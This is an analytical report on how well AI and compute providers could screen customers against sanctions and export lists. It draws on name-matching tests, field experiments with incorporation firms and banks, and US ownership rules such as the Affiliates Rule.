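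There is a similar dispute about airports. Samidh Chakrabarti and Aaron Strauss argued in 2002 that a terrorist group could send members on harmless trial flights, see who attracted extra searches, and send someone who didn't on the attack. Martonosi and Barnett reply that bad news from a trial can also make terrorists give up. In their example, a lone terrorist has a 60% chance of a thorough search, which would leave a 15% chance of success, and a 40% chance of an ordinary search, which would leave an 80% chance. The terrorist will attack only if the chance of success is at least 25%. Without a trial, the overall chance is 41%, so the attack goes ahead. With a trial, a terrorist who gets the thorough search gives up, and one who doesn't attacks and succeeds 80% of the time, so the overall chance falls to 32%.

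This result assumes there is only one person. By the same arithmetic, a group of two people rated independently would have a 64% chance of finding a member who escapes the thorough search, and would succeed 51% of the time. Martonosi and Barnett doubt that groups are so large or that their members' ratings are so independent, since intelligence services may notice connections between members. People seeking AI access seem to have less reason to give up, because a refused applicant usually loses little more than some time.

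A shared list of refused customers, like the register of bans that Feldman and colleagues propose for biological tools, makes repeated attempts harder because the first refusal puts the customer on every other provider's list. The table shows the chance that at least one provider accepts a listed company. The middle column gives that chance if each later provider recognises a customer on the shared list 80% of the time.

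| Attempts | No shared list, independent checks | Shared list, 80% recognition | Shared list, perfect recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| 3 | 89% | 69% | 51% |
| 5 | 97% | 80% | 51% |

Sharing the names of refused and banned customers between providers doesn't improve the first check, but it limits what a customer can gain by trying again. It can also raise coverage of people who are on no government list. If one provider bans a lone attacker for what they did with its model, others can then refuse that person by name, though someone must first catch the attacker by some means other than a list.

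The best evidence on shared registers comes from medicine. Many American states keep registers of opioid prescriptions so that doctors can spot patients who get opioids from several doctors. *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare* (Buchmueller and Carey, 2017) found that registers had no effect where checking them was optional. This is not surprising, since fewer than one in ten Florida doctors had created a login in the first year of that state's register. Where states made doctors check, the share of patients in the Medicare drug programme with five or more prescribers fell by 8%, and the share using five or more pharmacies fell by more than 15%.

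Those effects are useful but modest. Some patients went to prescribers in other states, whose registers mostly weren't connected. The fall in opioid poisonings was not statistically significant. The laws that made doctors check every patient reduced excessive quantities the most. A shared register would probably help AI companies less, because a patient generally has to collect the drugs under a consistent name, while a banned customer may come back under a different one.

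Providers could also pool what they know about customers' behaviour. In *Project Aurora*, the Bank for International Settlements simulated banks analysing payments together. Joint analysis found up to three times as many complex money-laundering schemes as separate analysis and cut false positives by up to 80%. These are best cases from simulated data, and the Bank is still looking for real-world tests.

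Sharing also spreads mistakes. Ramirez's problem arose because a credit agency sold its alerts to many businesses. The class action over those alerts covered 8,185 people, and the agency had sent reports on 1,853 of them to potential lenders within seven months. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled* (2021), the Supreme Court overturned a $40 million award and ruled that only those 1,853 people had suffered a concrete harm. A mistaken entry in a register shared by AI developers could shut a researcher out of every leading model, rather than just one developer's, until somebody corrects it.

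### Effects outside the formula

The formula covers only dangerous customers who apply, so it leaves out anyone whom screening deters from applying. Deterrence could matter more than everything else in the calculation. If checks deterred a fifth of dangerous customers and caught 3.9% of the rest, they would stop about 23% in total, mostly through deterrence.

It is hard to tell whether a fifth is plausible, because nobody records the applications people decide not to make. If suspicious applications fall after a provider introduces checks, dangerous customers may have given up, gone elsewhere or learned to look respectable. Morral's *Understanding the Role of Deterrence in Counterterrorism Security* describes deterrence as poorly measured and understood, and warns that deterring an attack on one target can increase the danger to another. Adding deterrence to Stewart and Mueller's airline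 model raises the overall risk reduction from 93% to more than 98%, but they estimate deterrence, like the disruption rates, largely by judgement.

Martonosi and Barnett's deterrence threshold suggests which customers might stay away. An applicant who faces a 3.9% catch rate has a 96% chance of success, which would deter only someone who needs near certainty. A listed company in the illustrative example has a 61% chance of success on its first attempt, and might be deterred. The list gives a lone individual with no record no reason to stay away. So if customers judge the odds correctly, a list mainly deters the kinds of customers it would catch.

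They may misjudge the odds. The National Research Council notes that a test set so leniently that it finds few spies can still discourage spying, especially if employees don't know how lenient it is. The effect would fade if everyone knew that nobody failed. An AI provider that wanted this deterrence would have a reason to keep its catch rate secret, which would also make it difficult for outsiders to find out whether the checks worked.

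The formula also ignores the costs that screening imposes on customers who get through. Moneyness (2023), a blog about money, discusses data from six Dutch police investigations in which smuggling drug money from the Netherlands to Colombia cost about 10–15% of the cash. The blog argues that traffickers would not have paid so much if controls on banks did nothing. This is a fair point, and a count of intercepted payments would miss this effect. But the cash still got to Colombia. Levi, Reuter and Haliday (2018), in *Can the AML/CTF systems be evaluated without better data?*, found no credible estimates of how much money criminals launder in total, or of most of the harms that the controls are supposed to prevent, so it is difficult to say how much the extra cost achieved.

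The calculation also leaves out the value of records that help investigators later. If the police use a provider's records to arrest a hacker, the hacker's original sign-up still counts as a complete failure, even though the arrest may prevent further attacks.

The catch rate counts every dangerous attempt equally, but a few customers could do most of the harm. In the example where one dangerous customer in ten is a listed company, suppose those companies would cause half the damage. Stopping 39% of them would prevent about 19% of the damage, five times the catch rate. If instead nearly all the expected damage came from one individual seeking help with a pathogen, the same check would prevent almost none of it.

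## Tests of name-matching software

The easiest of the five factors in the catch rate to measure is m, the chance that the software flags a listed customer whose real name the provider knows. Researchers and financial regulators have tested this, usually by taking names from a public sanctions list, altering some of them and counting how many the software still finds. Most systems do well when the customer's name matches the list exactly, but they do worse, sometimes much worse, when the spelling differs.

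### From a name to an alert

Fuzzy matching usually takes five steps. First, the software cleans the name by converting it to lower case, removing punctuation and accents, and perhaps writing out abbreviations such as "Ltd" in full. Second, it handles names from other alphabets. Arabic and Russian names have several common spellings in Latin letters, so the software may compare the customer's name with every spelling and alias on the list, or with the name in its original script.

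In the third step, the software gives each pair of names a similarity score from 0 to 100. The score can be based on edit distance, the number of letters you would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one name into the other. If that number is a tenth of the length of the longer name, the score is 90. Jaro-Winkler, another common measure, counts the letters that two names share in roughly the same positions and gives extra weight to matches at the beginning. The US Treasury's search tool uses both, according to Allen and Hatfield's *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (2025), a Federal Reserve staff study. In the fourth step, the software flags every pair that reaches a threshold, such as 85. In the fifth, software or staff compare other details, such as dates of birth.

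Suppose a sanctions list includes an invented man called Abd al-Rahman Karim. In Turkey, his first name would normally be spelled Abdurrahman. Without spaces and punctuation, both versions of the full name have 16 letters and differ in two, so the score is 14/16, or 87.5. The table compares him with three harmless customers.

| Customer | Listed man? | Letters changed | Score | Threshold of 90 | Threshold of 85 |
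|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdurrahman Karim | Yes | 2 | 87.5 | Missed | Flagged |
| Abd al-Rahman Karam | No | 1 | 93.8 | Flagged | Flagged |
| Abd al-Rahman Hakim | No | 2 | 87.5 | Cleared | Flagged |
| Abd al-Rahman Salim | No | 2 | 87.5 | Cleared | Flagged |

At a threshold of 90, the software misses the listed man and flags Karam, who is not on the list. At 85, it flags the listed man but also flags two more people who are not on the list. No threshold would flag only the listed man, because Karam scores higher than he does and the other two have the same score as him.

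Dates of birth can distinguish many harmless customers from the listed people whose names they resemble. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, which tested language models as reviewers, also tested a simple rule that cleared a flagged customer only if the dates clearly conflicted. The rule cut the number of harmless customers under suspicion from 1,653 to 298. It cleared no listed people, excluding 21 test customers whose dates the researcher had constructed incorrectly. The test somewhat favored the rule because the harmless namesakes were all at least five years older or younger than the listed person.

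### Foreign spellings and company names

The same test also measured how often fuzzy matching found listed people. It used 1,200 synthetic customers based on real entries in the UK and EU sanctions lists, 200 for each of six ways of writing a name, and a threshold of 85. The software found every customer who used the exact name, a listed alias, a different word order or a shortened name, and 99% of those with typing errors. When names had Turkish spellings, it found 90.5% of customers with Russian or other Cyrillic names but only 69% of those with Arabic names.

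Adding a second method, which turns names into numbers and can compare them across alphabets, raised the figure for Arabic names to 74%. The second method found 22 more listed people across all six groups, but it also flagged about 500 more harmless customers out of 11,000.

The name on a real document can differ from the listed name in more than one way. In 2023, a passport that used a variant spelling and left out a middle name got past a British bank, according to MPA's *Russian sanctions breach costs Bank of Scotland £160,000*. A test that changes names in only one way at a time may therefore overstate how well the software handles ordinary documents.

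Language models may score names better than fuzzy matching does. Allen and Hatfield took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from US sanctions lists and paired each with an identical copy, a variation that should match, a near miss that should not, and something unrelated. They scored the 2,756 pairs with several fuzzy methods and eight language models. The listed name "Havin Bank Limited", for example, should match "Havin Bank Ltd" but not "Haven Banking Co." Edit distance is a poor guide here, because shortening "Limited" to "Ltd" takes four deletions, while changing "Havin" to "Haven" takes only one replacement.

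Averaged over thresholds from 80 to 95, the four larger language models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best fuzzy method and found 11% more true matches. The fuzzy methods gave similar scores to true variations and near misses, so raising the threshold lost many true matches. The language models mostly gave scores close to 0 or 100, so changing the threshold had little effect on their results.

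The reduction in false positives is impressive, and newer models would probably do at least as well. The gain in detection is harder to apply to people, because Allen and Hatfield left out individuals' names, which raise problems of sound and transliteration that they considered beyond the study's scope. Their organisations and addresses came from ten countries that use the Latin alphabet, such as France and Australia, while the most common original languages on the US lists include Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi. Another language model, GPT-4o, wrote the variations and near misses. The researchers reviewed its output, but the test may still favour systems whose standard for a plausible variation is similar to GPT-4o's.

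The larger language models are also slow. They took about three minutes to compare 400 pairs, while the fuzzy methods took seven milliseconds. At that rate, comparing one customer with 3,000 listed people would take a larger model more than 20 minutes. Allen and Hatfield suggest using fuzzy matching for the easy pairs and a language model only for the uncertain ones. In their test, this cut the time by 45% without losing accuracy. However, if fuzzy matching gives a listed person a very low score, that pair is never passed to the language model.

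### Results from working firms

Financial supervisors test the systems that firms use, with the firms' own settings. *Sanctions systems and controls* (2023), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes a tool the FCA built for this. Firms run test data containing listed names through their systems, and the FCA checks which names the systems find.

The FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026) reports that 90% of the alerts in the regulator's tests identified the right party when names matched exactly, and 75% did when names differed slightly. As worded, these are shares of alerts, not of listed names. A name that set off no alert may not count in either figure, so the share of listed names that firms found could be lower.

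Some failures had little to do with spelling. Honorifics and other titles pushed some scores below the threshold. Some systems skipped one-word names and names containing digits by default. Some long names exceeded a character limit and failed without an alert. In several cases, the firm had to ask its software supplier to explain the failure.

Finland's financial supervisor (FIN-FSA) found similar variation among 17 banks and payment companies. Its *Thematic review concerning sanctions screening* (2026) describes two sets of test names, one copied exactly from official lists and one with changes such as a missing letter or an altered date of birth. Four companies did poorly even on the exact names, and only seven did well in customer screening on the altered ones. Companies that outsourced the maintenance of their systems did worse on both sets, which matters for AI companies because many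 would probably buy their screening from a supplier.

Repeated testing seems to help. AML Analytics, which sells such tests, ran one for the South African Reserve Bank in 2014. AML Analytics' *Thematic Review* reports that 30 institutions scored an average of 83% on exact names and 70% on altered ones. In a 2017 follow-up, the averages were 93% and 89% (AML Analytics, 2025). The *Sanctions Screening Testing Thematic Review* (2021) from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) gives global benchmarks of 97% for exact names and 91% for altered ones as of July 2020. An illustrative m of 0.9 is therefore reasonable for a well-maintained system facing small spelling changes, but too high for some transliterated names. With an m of 0.69, the result for Turkish spellings of Arabic names, the illustrative catch rate would fall from 3.9% to 3.0%.

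Outside the tests, the FCA's 2026 report also says that 95% of firms that reported automated or repeated screening had not found any true match among their clients since 2022. Perhaps very few listed people apply to these firms under their own names, or perhaps the systems miss some who do. The number of alerts can't show which explanation is right.

### Starling Bank and the missing names

Even excellent matching software catches little if the firm loads the wrong list. Starling Bank, a British app-based bank, grew from about 43,000 customers in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2023. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that, because of a wrong setting, the bank had since July 2017 compared individual customers with only 39 of the 3,088 people on the UK list, those with UK citizenship or residency.

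Starling discovered the fault in January 2023, when a review found that the system had produced no sanctions alerts about individual customers for seven months. At least one listed person opened an account. The bank had no formal method for testing the system and did not track how many alerts it produced. Either measure would probably have exposed the fault much earlier. The FCA had written to Starling in March 2021 that the bank was checking customers only against listed people with links to the UK.

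If all 3,088 people had been equally likely to apply, m could not have exceeded 1.3%. The true figure was probably higher, because listed people living in Britain have more use for a British bank account than those living abroad. Even so, the wrong setting could have done far more damage than any of the spelling problems in the laboratory tests.

A separate control at Starling, meant to keep out customers the bank had expelled over financial crime, also failed. It had not updated correctly, and 294 of those customers opened new accounts. This failure is directly relevant to bans by AI companies. In September 2024, the FCA fined Starling £28.96 million for the sanctions failures and for opening more than 54,000 accounts for high-risk customers, which the bank had agreed not to do.

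### What an AI account gives the software to match

All of these tests start with a listed name, so they don't measure how often screening misses dangerous people who are on no list or who sign up with somebody else's name. Testers also tend to alter names by formula, while a person who wants to hide can choose how to alter theirs. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026), a public benchmark for matching sanctions records, explicitly excludes deliberate evasion.

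AI companies also have less information to match than banks do. For many accounts, they may have little more than an email address, a payment method and whatever name the user typed, which could be a nickname, a single word or a word followed by numbers. Some of the systems the FCA tested would have skipped such names.

A payment card may supply a fuller name, but the cardholder could be the user's relative or employer, or a proxy reseller, a service that opens accounts with an AI company and sells access to others. The issuing bank may already have screened the cardholder. That helps only if the bank's country enforces the relevant sanctions, and it reveals little about who is using the account.

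AI companies may also get more false positives than the earlier example assumed, often without dates of birth to clear them. When Starling rescreened 3.5 million customers after correcting its settings, it got about 48,000 alerts, or 1.4 for every 100 customers. At that rate, an AI company with 10 million customers would get about 137,000 alerts, nearly three times as many as in the example. Banks do not always have good data either. The FCA found customer records with missing or placeholder dates of birth.

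In *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026), OpenSanctions, which supplies sanctions data, argues that language models can also tell namesakes apart by using the kind of context people use when they ask "Which Stephen?", such as where somebody went to school. This could make sanctions lists more useful to firms that know a lot about their customers, but an email address and a card number provide hardly any such context.

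Matching should work better for businesses. In its organisation check, OpenAI can ask for a legal name, an address and a tax or registration number. Allen and Hatfield tested matching on company names and addresses, and a registration number can identify a company however it spells its name, if the list includes the number. But a company trying to avoid a match can apply through a subsidiary with its own name, address and number, and better matching of those details would not reveal who owns the subsidiary.

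## Field experiments on whether firms identify their customers

Matching software can only check the names a seller gives it, so the seller first has to find out who the customer is. This step is *i* in the catch-rate formula. The best evidence on it comes from experiments in which researchers posing as customers wrote to thousands of firms and recorded what the firms asked for. Many were willing to sell without knowing who was buying, and obvious warning signs changed their behaviour surprisingly little.

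### Twenty-one consultants who did not exist

In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested incorporation firms, which set up companies for clients. Many are law or accounting firms. International rules expect them to collect proof of who their customers are, because shell companies that can't be traced to their owners are useful for hiding bribes or evading sanctions. The researchers found 3,773 incorporation firms in 182 countries through Google searches and sent them 7,466 emails from 21 fictitious consultants. Each consultant wanted a company in order to limit liability, pay less tax and keep business confidential. Nearly all the consultants also asked which identity documents the firm would need.

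The researchers randomly chose which email each firm received, so they could attribute differences in the replies to the emails rather than to the firms. The low-risk consultants came from eight rich countries with little corruption, such as Norway and New Zealand. Others came from countries with a reputation for corruption, such as Uzbekistan, and worked in government procurement. A third group had Lebanese, Pakistani, Palestinian or Yemeni citizenship and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities, which international guidelines treat as a sign of possible terrorist financing. Some low-risk consultants also mentioned the identification rules, the penalties for breaking them, or an extra payment for confidentiality.

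A reply met the full standard only if it refused the customer or demanded a certified copy of a government photo ID. By that measure, 48% of replies failed, including some from firms that would have accepted an ordinary passport scan, which is easier to fake but can still help the police. In 22% of replies, firms offered a company without asking for any identity papers, which is harder to excuse. One firm told a customer with the terrorist-financing profile that it could set up the company anonymously "for an extra $25".

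### The Dodgy Shopping Count

Findley and colleagues summarise the results in a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of firms a customer must approach before one offers a company without asking for identity papers. They calculate it by dividing the number of emails sent by the number of such offers. In the international sample, which included only a few American firms, low-risk consultants sent 1,118 emails and got 97 such offers, a count of 11.5. Consultants with the terrorist-financing profile sent 425 emails and got 23, a count of 18.5.

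| Customer | Emails | No reply | Offers without any ID | Dodgy Shopping Count | Replies asking for certified ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 1,118 | 45% | 97 | 11.5 | 34% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 54% | 38 | 11.3 | 33% |
| Terrorist-financing risk | 425 | 58% | 23 | 18.5 | 37% |

The higher count is a real difference but not much of an obstacle. If firms decide independently, a customer with the terrorist-financing profile has a better than even chance of an offer after 13 emails and a 94% chance after 50, which one person could send in an afternoon.

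Among firms that replied, about a third asked for certified papers whichever consultant had written, as the last column of the table shows. Findley and colleagues write that firms were less likely to demand certified papers from the corruption-risk customers. This is true as a share of all emails (15% against 19%), but mostly because firms replied to those customers less often.

Counting non-replies as successful screening favors the firms. To test whether firms were screening by not replying, the researchers sent those that had never replied a harmless message asking whether they were still in business. More than 90% did not answer that either. Most non-replies therefore had nothing to do with risk, although the extra 13 percentage points for the terrorist-financing profile probably did.

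### Strict tax havens and lax rich countries

Anonymous companies were hardest to buy from firms in tax havens, where the count was 25.2, compared with 12 in developing countries and 7.8 in rich ones. No firm in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas offered a company without asking for identity papers, while Britain, Australia, Canada and the United States ranked near the bottom. *Anonymous shell companies*, a journal article by Allred, Findley and colleagues covering 1,639 firms in 176 countries, also found that firms in rich countries complied less than those in developing countries.

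Findley and colleagues sensibly conclude that cost can't be the main reason firms fail to identify their customers, since firms in poorer countries do it better. In several countries where the government licenses and inspects incorporation firms, the firms had near-perfect results. The United States did not regulate these firms, and only 10 of the 1,722 in the American sample asked for certified identity papers. Of the American firms that replied, 41.5% asked for no identity papers, compared with 16.5% in the international sample.

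Telling firms about the rules made no significant difference, so ignorance was not the main problem either. Abroad, mentioning penalties from the Financial Action Task Force, which sets the international standard, had no clear effect on offers without ID. But when emails to American firms mentioned that the Internal Revenue Service enforced the rules, such offers fell from 11.1% to 7.6% of emails. Firms seem to respond more to a tax agency that can audit them than to an international body without that power.

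The evidence on bribes is mixed. When customers offered extra money for confidentiality, the share of emails that led to a demand for certified papers fell from 18.9% to 14.2%. Findley and colleagues conclude that a significant proportion of firms can be bribed. However, the share that led to an offer requiring no ID also fell, from 8.7% to 6.0%, though that change was not statistically significant. The money may have persuaded some firms to relax their checks and put others off altogether.

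### Ten years of stricter rules

*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compares the original experiment with the researchers' 2020–21 repeat, which used about 5,400 emails. Offers that required no ID rose from 8.7% of emails to 10%, and the Dodgy Shopping Count fell from about 11 to 10. Demands for certified documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, but outright refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.5%.

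Among the firms that were willing to sell, 34% wanted certified papers in the first round and another 36% wanted papers of some kind. In the second round, 23% wanted certified papers, 37% wanted papers of some kind, and 40% wanted nothing. The researchers call their conclusions tentative because the second round used a more thorough search for firms and the industry had changed. There is no sign that screening improved between the rounds, though it would be rash to conclude that it got worse.

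Governments passed a lot of legislation on company ownership between the two rounds, much of it in 2012 and 2013, which might have been expected to change how firms behaved. The paper also uses a database that scores the laws of 61 countries and territories from 1990 to 2015. In 2010, firms in places with stricter laws tended to be more careful, but the laws accounted for only about 17% of the variation in behaviour. American firms behaved much worse than US laws would have predicted.

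So firms tend to behave better in countries with stricter rules, but a decade of new rules produced no visible improvement. One possible reason is that many of the reforms created public registers of owners, which the experiment does not measure and whose entries are often unchecked. Governments can also loosen the rules. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that the US Treasury has exempted more than 99% of the entities that previously had to report their owners.

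### Customers with names on a sanctions list

In a related experiment, *Testing the Effectiveness of Targeted Financial Sanctions on Russia*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2022) wrote to incorporation firms under the names of six Russian officials from an actual sanctions list, changing only the middle initials. The United States and other countries had sanctioned the officials over the death in prison of Sergei Magnitsky, a Russian lawyer who had investigated corruption. Every result on the first page of a Google search for each name mentioned the case or the sanctions.

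In 2019 and 2020, using a sanctioned person's name hardly changed how firms responded. In countries with Magnitsky sanctions laws, firms ignored or refused 91% of the emails from sanctioned names and 89% of those from ordinary ones. With only 236 emails from sanctioned names, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but a working sanctions system should produce a large one. Requests for shell companies got fewer replies when they came from a sanctioned name, but the firms that the name deterred seem to have been the careful ones, which would otherwise have replied and asked for identification.

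The researchers tried again in May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The sanctions laws had not changed, but firms were far less willing to answer. According to UT Austin News' *Sanctions Against Russians Twice as Effective Since Ukraine Invasion* (2023), a sanctioned official needed an average of 14 emails to get an anonymous company in 2020 and about twice as many by mid-2022. Firms in countries without the sanctions laws also became more reluctant, which suggests that the war caused most of the change. But reluctance grew more where the laws existed, so the laws probably gave worried firms an extra reason to refuse.

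Of the experiments, this one comes closest to list-based screening, though it tests only the start of the process. A firm that replied and asked for a passport might have checked the name against a list later. But firms that never ask have no verified name to check, and sending 28 emails is still little work for a sanctioned official.

### Banks and their standard replies

Banks are larger and much more heavily regulated than incorporation firms, so one would expect them to be more careful. In *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) tested this by asking the world's internationally connected banks for company accounts. This time they used real companies, because lying to a bank in writing can be a crime. They had set up the companies in places that signal different risks, including New Zealand, the British Virgin Islands, Bangladesh and Pakistan.

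An earlier draft, *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021), describes sending 15,563 emails to about 5,000 banks. Banks replied to 22.7% of the emails. Risk made little difference to whether they replied, offered an account or asked who owned the company. Banks were more likely to turn away a Pakistani company, or one whose owner insisted on secrecy, but they did not examine such customers more closely. They also treated a company with $30 million of business much like one with $500,000. The 116 scholars asked to predict the results expected banks to be far more sensitive to risk.

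Banks ignored the larger sums, which greed would not explain. The researchers think that bank staff were following scripts, standard procedures that they apply to everyone who writes in. Treating Bangladesh like New Zealand would matter much less if a bank demanded proper proof of ownership from every company. But ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) notes that about a third of the replies asking for identification did not say that it had to be the beneficial owner's, so an employee's passport might have been enough.

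### Nominees

Even a firm that identifies its own customer can help hide that customer from the next seller by supplying a nominee, a person who serves as a company's director or shareholder on someone else's behalf. Nominees have many lawful uses, but they can keep the real owner's name off a company's public documents.

Nielson and Sharman (2022), in *Signatures for Sale*, a report for the World Bank and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, searched the replies to about 20,000 emails from the later experiments for offers of nominees. They report that 14% of firms willing to do business offered a nominee, though none of the emails had asked for one. Their count includes 75 replies that refused the customer, and without those the share is about 12%.

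Of the 398 remaining offers, 287 came from firms that also asked for the real owner's photo ID or a meeting in person. These firms were following the identification rules, and the police could in principle get the owner's name from them. An AI company that later sold access to the new shell company could not force the firms to disclose that name. If it relied on the shell company's public papers, it would check the nominee's name against its lists and find no match.

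Governments can make this harder, as New Zealand did. In 2009 the Thai authorities stopped a plane carrying North Korean weapons to Iran. A New Zealand shell company had leased it, and the company's only director was a recent immigrant whom an incorporation firm paid $15 per signature. New Zealand later required every company to have a director living locally (or, in some cases, in Australia) and set up a 17-member enforcement team. When Nielson and Sharman formed a company there in 2018, they found that local firms would no longer supply nominee directors, because the directors could be held liable. Criminal use of New Zealand companies seems to have fallen significantly, even though the changes affected fewer than 1% of the 550,000 companies on the register.

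### From shell companies to computing power

None of these experiments approached an AI company or a cloud provider, and incorporation firms are probably less likely than either to identify their customers. Many of an incorporation firm's customers want confidentiality, so the firm has a commercial reason not to ask questions. An AI company sells answers or computing power, which are still useful to a customer who has shown a passport. It can also watch what customers do and cut them off, whereas an incorporation firm may hear little from a client after the sale.

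*Global Shell Games* also recorded only email replies. The researchers bought no companies, and some firms that asked for nothing by email might have wanted a passport before taking payment. I would not put much weight on that possibility, since the customers had usually raised the question of documents themselves and the researchers pressed for an answer if a firm ignored it. A more important limitation is that firms that asked for certified papers might have accepted forged ones or a nominee's, so the results probably overstate how often firms would have learned who the customer was.

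The illustrative value of *i* in the catch-rate formula was 0.6. That is roughly the share of willing sellers in the 2020–21 round that asked for identity papers of any kind, so it would fit that round only if every such request would have revealed the customer's true identity. If only requests for certified papers had done so, *i* would be 0.23 and the catch rate would fall from 3.9% to 1.5%. These figures come from another trade and can't serve as estimates for AI, but they suggest that 0.6 is not a pessimistic guess.

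Large cloud companies may well do better than that, because they have compliance departments and reputations to protect. The bank experiment is a reason for some caution, since size and regulation did not make banks look harder at risky customers. Cloud and AI companies also sign up most small customers through automated forms, so if the form has no question about who owns a company, no employee will think to ask.

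Small compute providers may be less careful, because checks cost small firms relatively more. Ağca, Slutzky and Zeume (2026), in *The Weight of Compliance*, found that tougher enforcement of US money-laundering rules raised costs disproportionately for small banks, which shrank in the most exposed areas while large banks grew. Small compute providers under a similar duty might leave the market or save money by checking badly. Sellers within one country can also differ widely. Among American incorporation firms, the law firms ranked with the stricter countries, while the specialist incorporation services did worse than every country except Kenya.

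The same method could measure *i* for AI directly. Testers would apply to a random sample of providers, some as ordinary companies and some as companies that use a nominee to hide the real owner, and record how often each provider found out who the owner was. They would have to continue each application until the provider opened the account or refused, because many AI companies ask for identification only after a customer has signed up.

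## Companies owned by listed parties but missing from the lists

A provider can correctly identify a customer and still find no match, because that customer isn't on any list. Large groups have dozens or hundreds of subsidiaries, and new ones are easy to set up. The usual remedy is a rule that extends each listing to the companies the listed party owns. This raises coverage, the factor *c* in the catch-rate formula, without adding names to the lists. But it helps only if sellers can find out who owns their customers.

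### How the stakes add up

The US Treasury has long applied the 50 percent rule to its sanctions list, adding up all the listed parties' stakes in a company. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security adopted the same test for the Entity List in *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), usually called the Affiliates Rule.

In the bureau's example, two listed companies, A and B, own 35% and 15% of Company C. Together they own exactly half, so C faces the same restrictions as its owners. C owns half of Company D, so D is restricted too, although A and B together indirectly own only a quarter of it. Once listed parties own at least 50% of a company, the rule treats that company as fully listed when assessing the next company down the chain.

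The same all-or-nothing method can also leave companies out. Davis Polk's *BIS adopts 50% rule* (2025), a law firm's briefing, gives an example from the Treasury's guidance. A listed company, E, owns 49% of Company F, so F isn't covered. F owns 60% of Company G, and E owns the other 40%. G isn't covered either, because F's stake doesn't count and E's 40% isn't enough alone. Yet E has a claim on about 69% of G, and if F's other shareholders are small and scattered, E can probably run both companies.

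| Company | Who owns it | Listed owners' real share | Restricted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Listed A (35%) and listed B (15%) | 50% | Yes |
| D | C (50%) | 25% | Yes |
| F | Listed E (49%) | 49% | No |
| G | Listed E (40%) and F (60%) | About 69% | Probably not |

The last answer is only "probably not" because the Commerce Department has not explicitly said that it would count this way. Davis Polk expects it to, since the department copied the Treasury's rule.

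A real company, the investment firm UNIC Capital, is in almost this position. Before the rule came out, The Wire China, a news site that covers Chinese business, reported that the listed chipmaker SMIC owned 49.5% of UNIC. Another listed company, Wise Road Capital, had a small indirect interest through UNIC's other main shareholder, which brought the listed parties' real share to 55.7%. Under the Treasury's method, Wise Road's interest would count only if listed parties owned at least half of that other shareholder. Otherwise, UNIC would stay half a percentage point below the threshold.

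The Bureau of Industry and Security treats a listed party's significant minority stake in a customer, or directors shared with a listed company, as a red flag that calls for further checks. If the seller knows that a listed party owns part of a customer but doesn't know how much, it has to find out or apply for a licence. But a listed party's control of a customer does not, on its own, trigger an automatic ban.

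### The Affiliates Rule since September 2025

Before the Affiliates Rule, an Entity List entry covered a company's branches but not its legally separate subsidiaries, so the bureau had to list each one by name and was often slow to do so. The server maker Inspur was listed in 2023, but six of its subsidiaries were not added until March 2025, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US adds Chinese entities to export restrictions list, including Inspur units* (2025). SMIC was listed in December 2020 with ten subsidiaries. The Wire China found that two of its largest unlisted subsidiaries, with $10.5 billion in registered capital between them, were set up after the listing, and that a third, with $5 billion, was set up a few days before it.

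The new rule took effect on 29 September 2025. It would have covered all three companies even if no one at the bureau knew they existed, which is the main advantage of an ownership rule over a longer list.

The rule had been in force for six weeks when *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended it from 10 November 2025 and scheduled its return for 10 November 2026. On 9 November 2026, the bureau published *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), which moved the return date to 10 January 2027.

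The extension notice gives no reason, but on the same day China extended the suspension of its own export controls on 16 American entities, also by two months. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) quotes the Chinese commerce ministry as linking that decision to trade talks with the United States. The timing suggests that the Affiliates Rule has become a bargaining chip in those talks. For now, Entity List restrictions again do not cover legally separate subsidiaries, while the Treasury's rule still applies to companies owned by parties on the sanctions list.

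### Twenty thousand affiliates

WireScreen (2025), which sells data on Chinese companies, identified more than 20,000 Chinese entities that the Affiliates Rule would restrict because of who owns them. The Entity List named roughly 1,300 China-related parties. On those figures, a seller that only checked names against the list would recognise about 6% of the Chinese parties covered by the rule.

The 20,000 figure overstates the gap because it includes companies that have closed or lost their registration. WireScreen also found that only about a third of Entity List companies had any active subsidiaries above the threshold.

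Other counts also find many unlisted companies, but they are less precise. Kharon (2025) found "many thousands" of unlisted subsidiaries in nearly 100 jurisdictions, compared with 3,396 parties on the whole Entity List. Sayari's *BIS50* puts the number in the tens of thousands. Both companies also sell ownership data, so large numbers help their marketing. The Wire China has published counts too, but it is WireScreen's sister company and uses its data. Its *China and the U.S. Entity List* (2020) found at least 34 listed units of the defence group CETC and more than 330 unlisted affiliates.

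Government records provide a partial check. Since 2019, the bureau has added more than 140 Huawei subsidiaries to the Entity List by name, and Huawei still has others that are not on it. If one group can have that many, a total in the thousands for all listed parties is plausible.

The bureau also estimated that the suspension would save exporters 245 licence applications over the year, which is very few compared with 20,000 companies. Some exporters would no doubt refuse a restricted customer rather than apply, but most of these affiliates probably also never try to buy controlled American technology.

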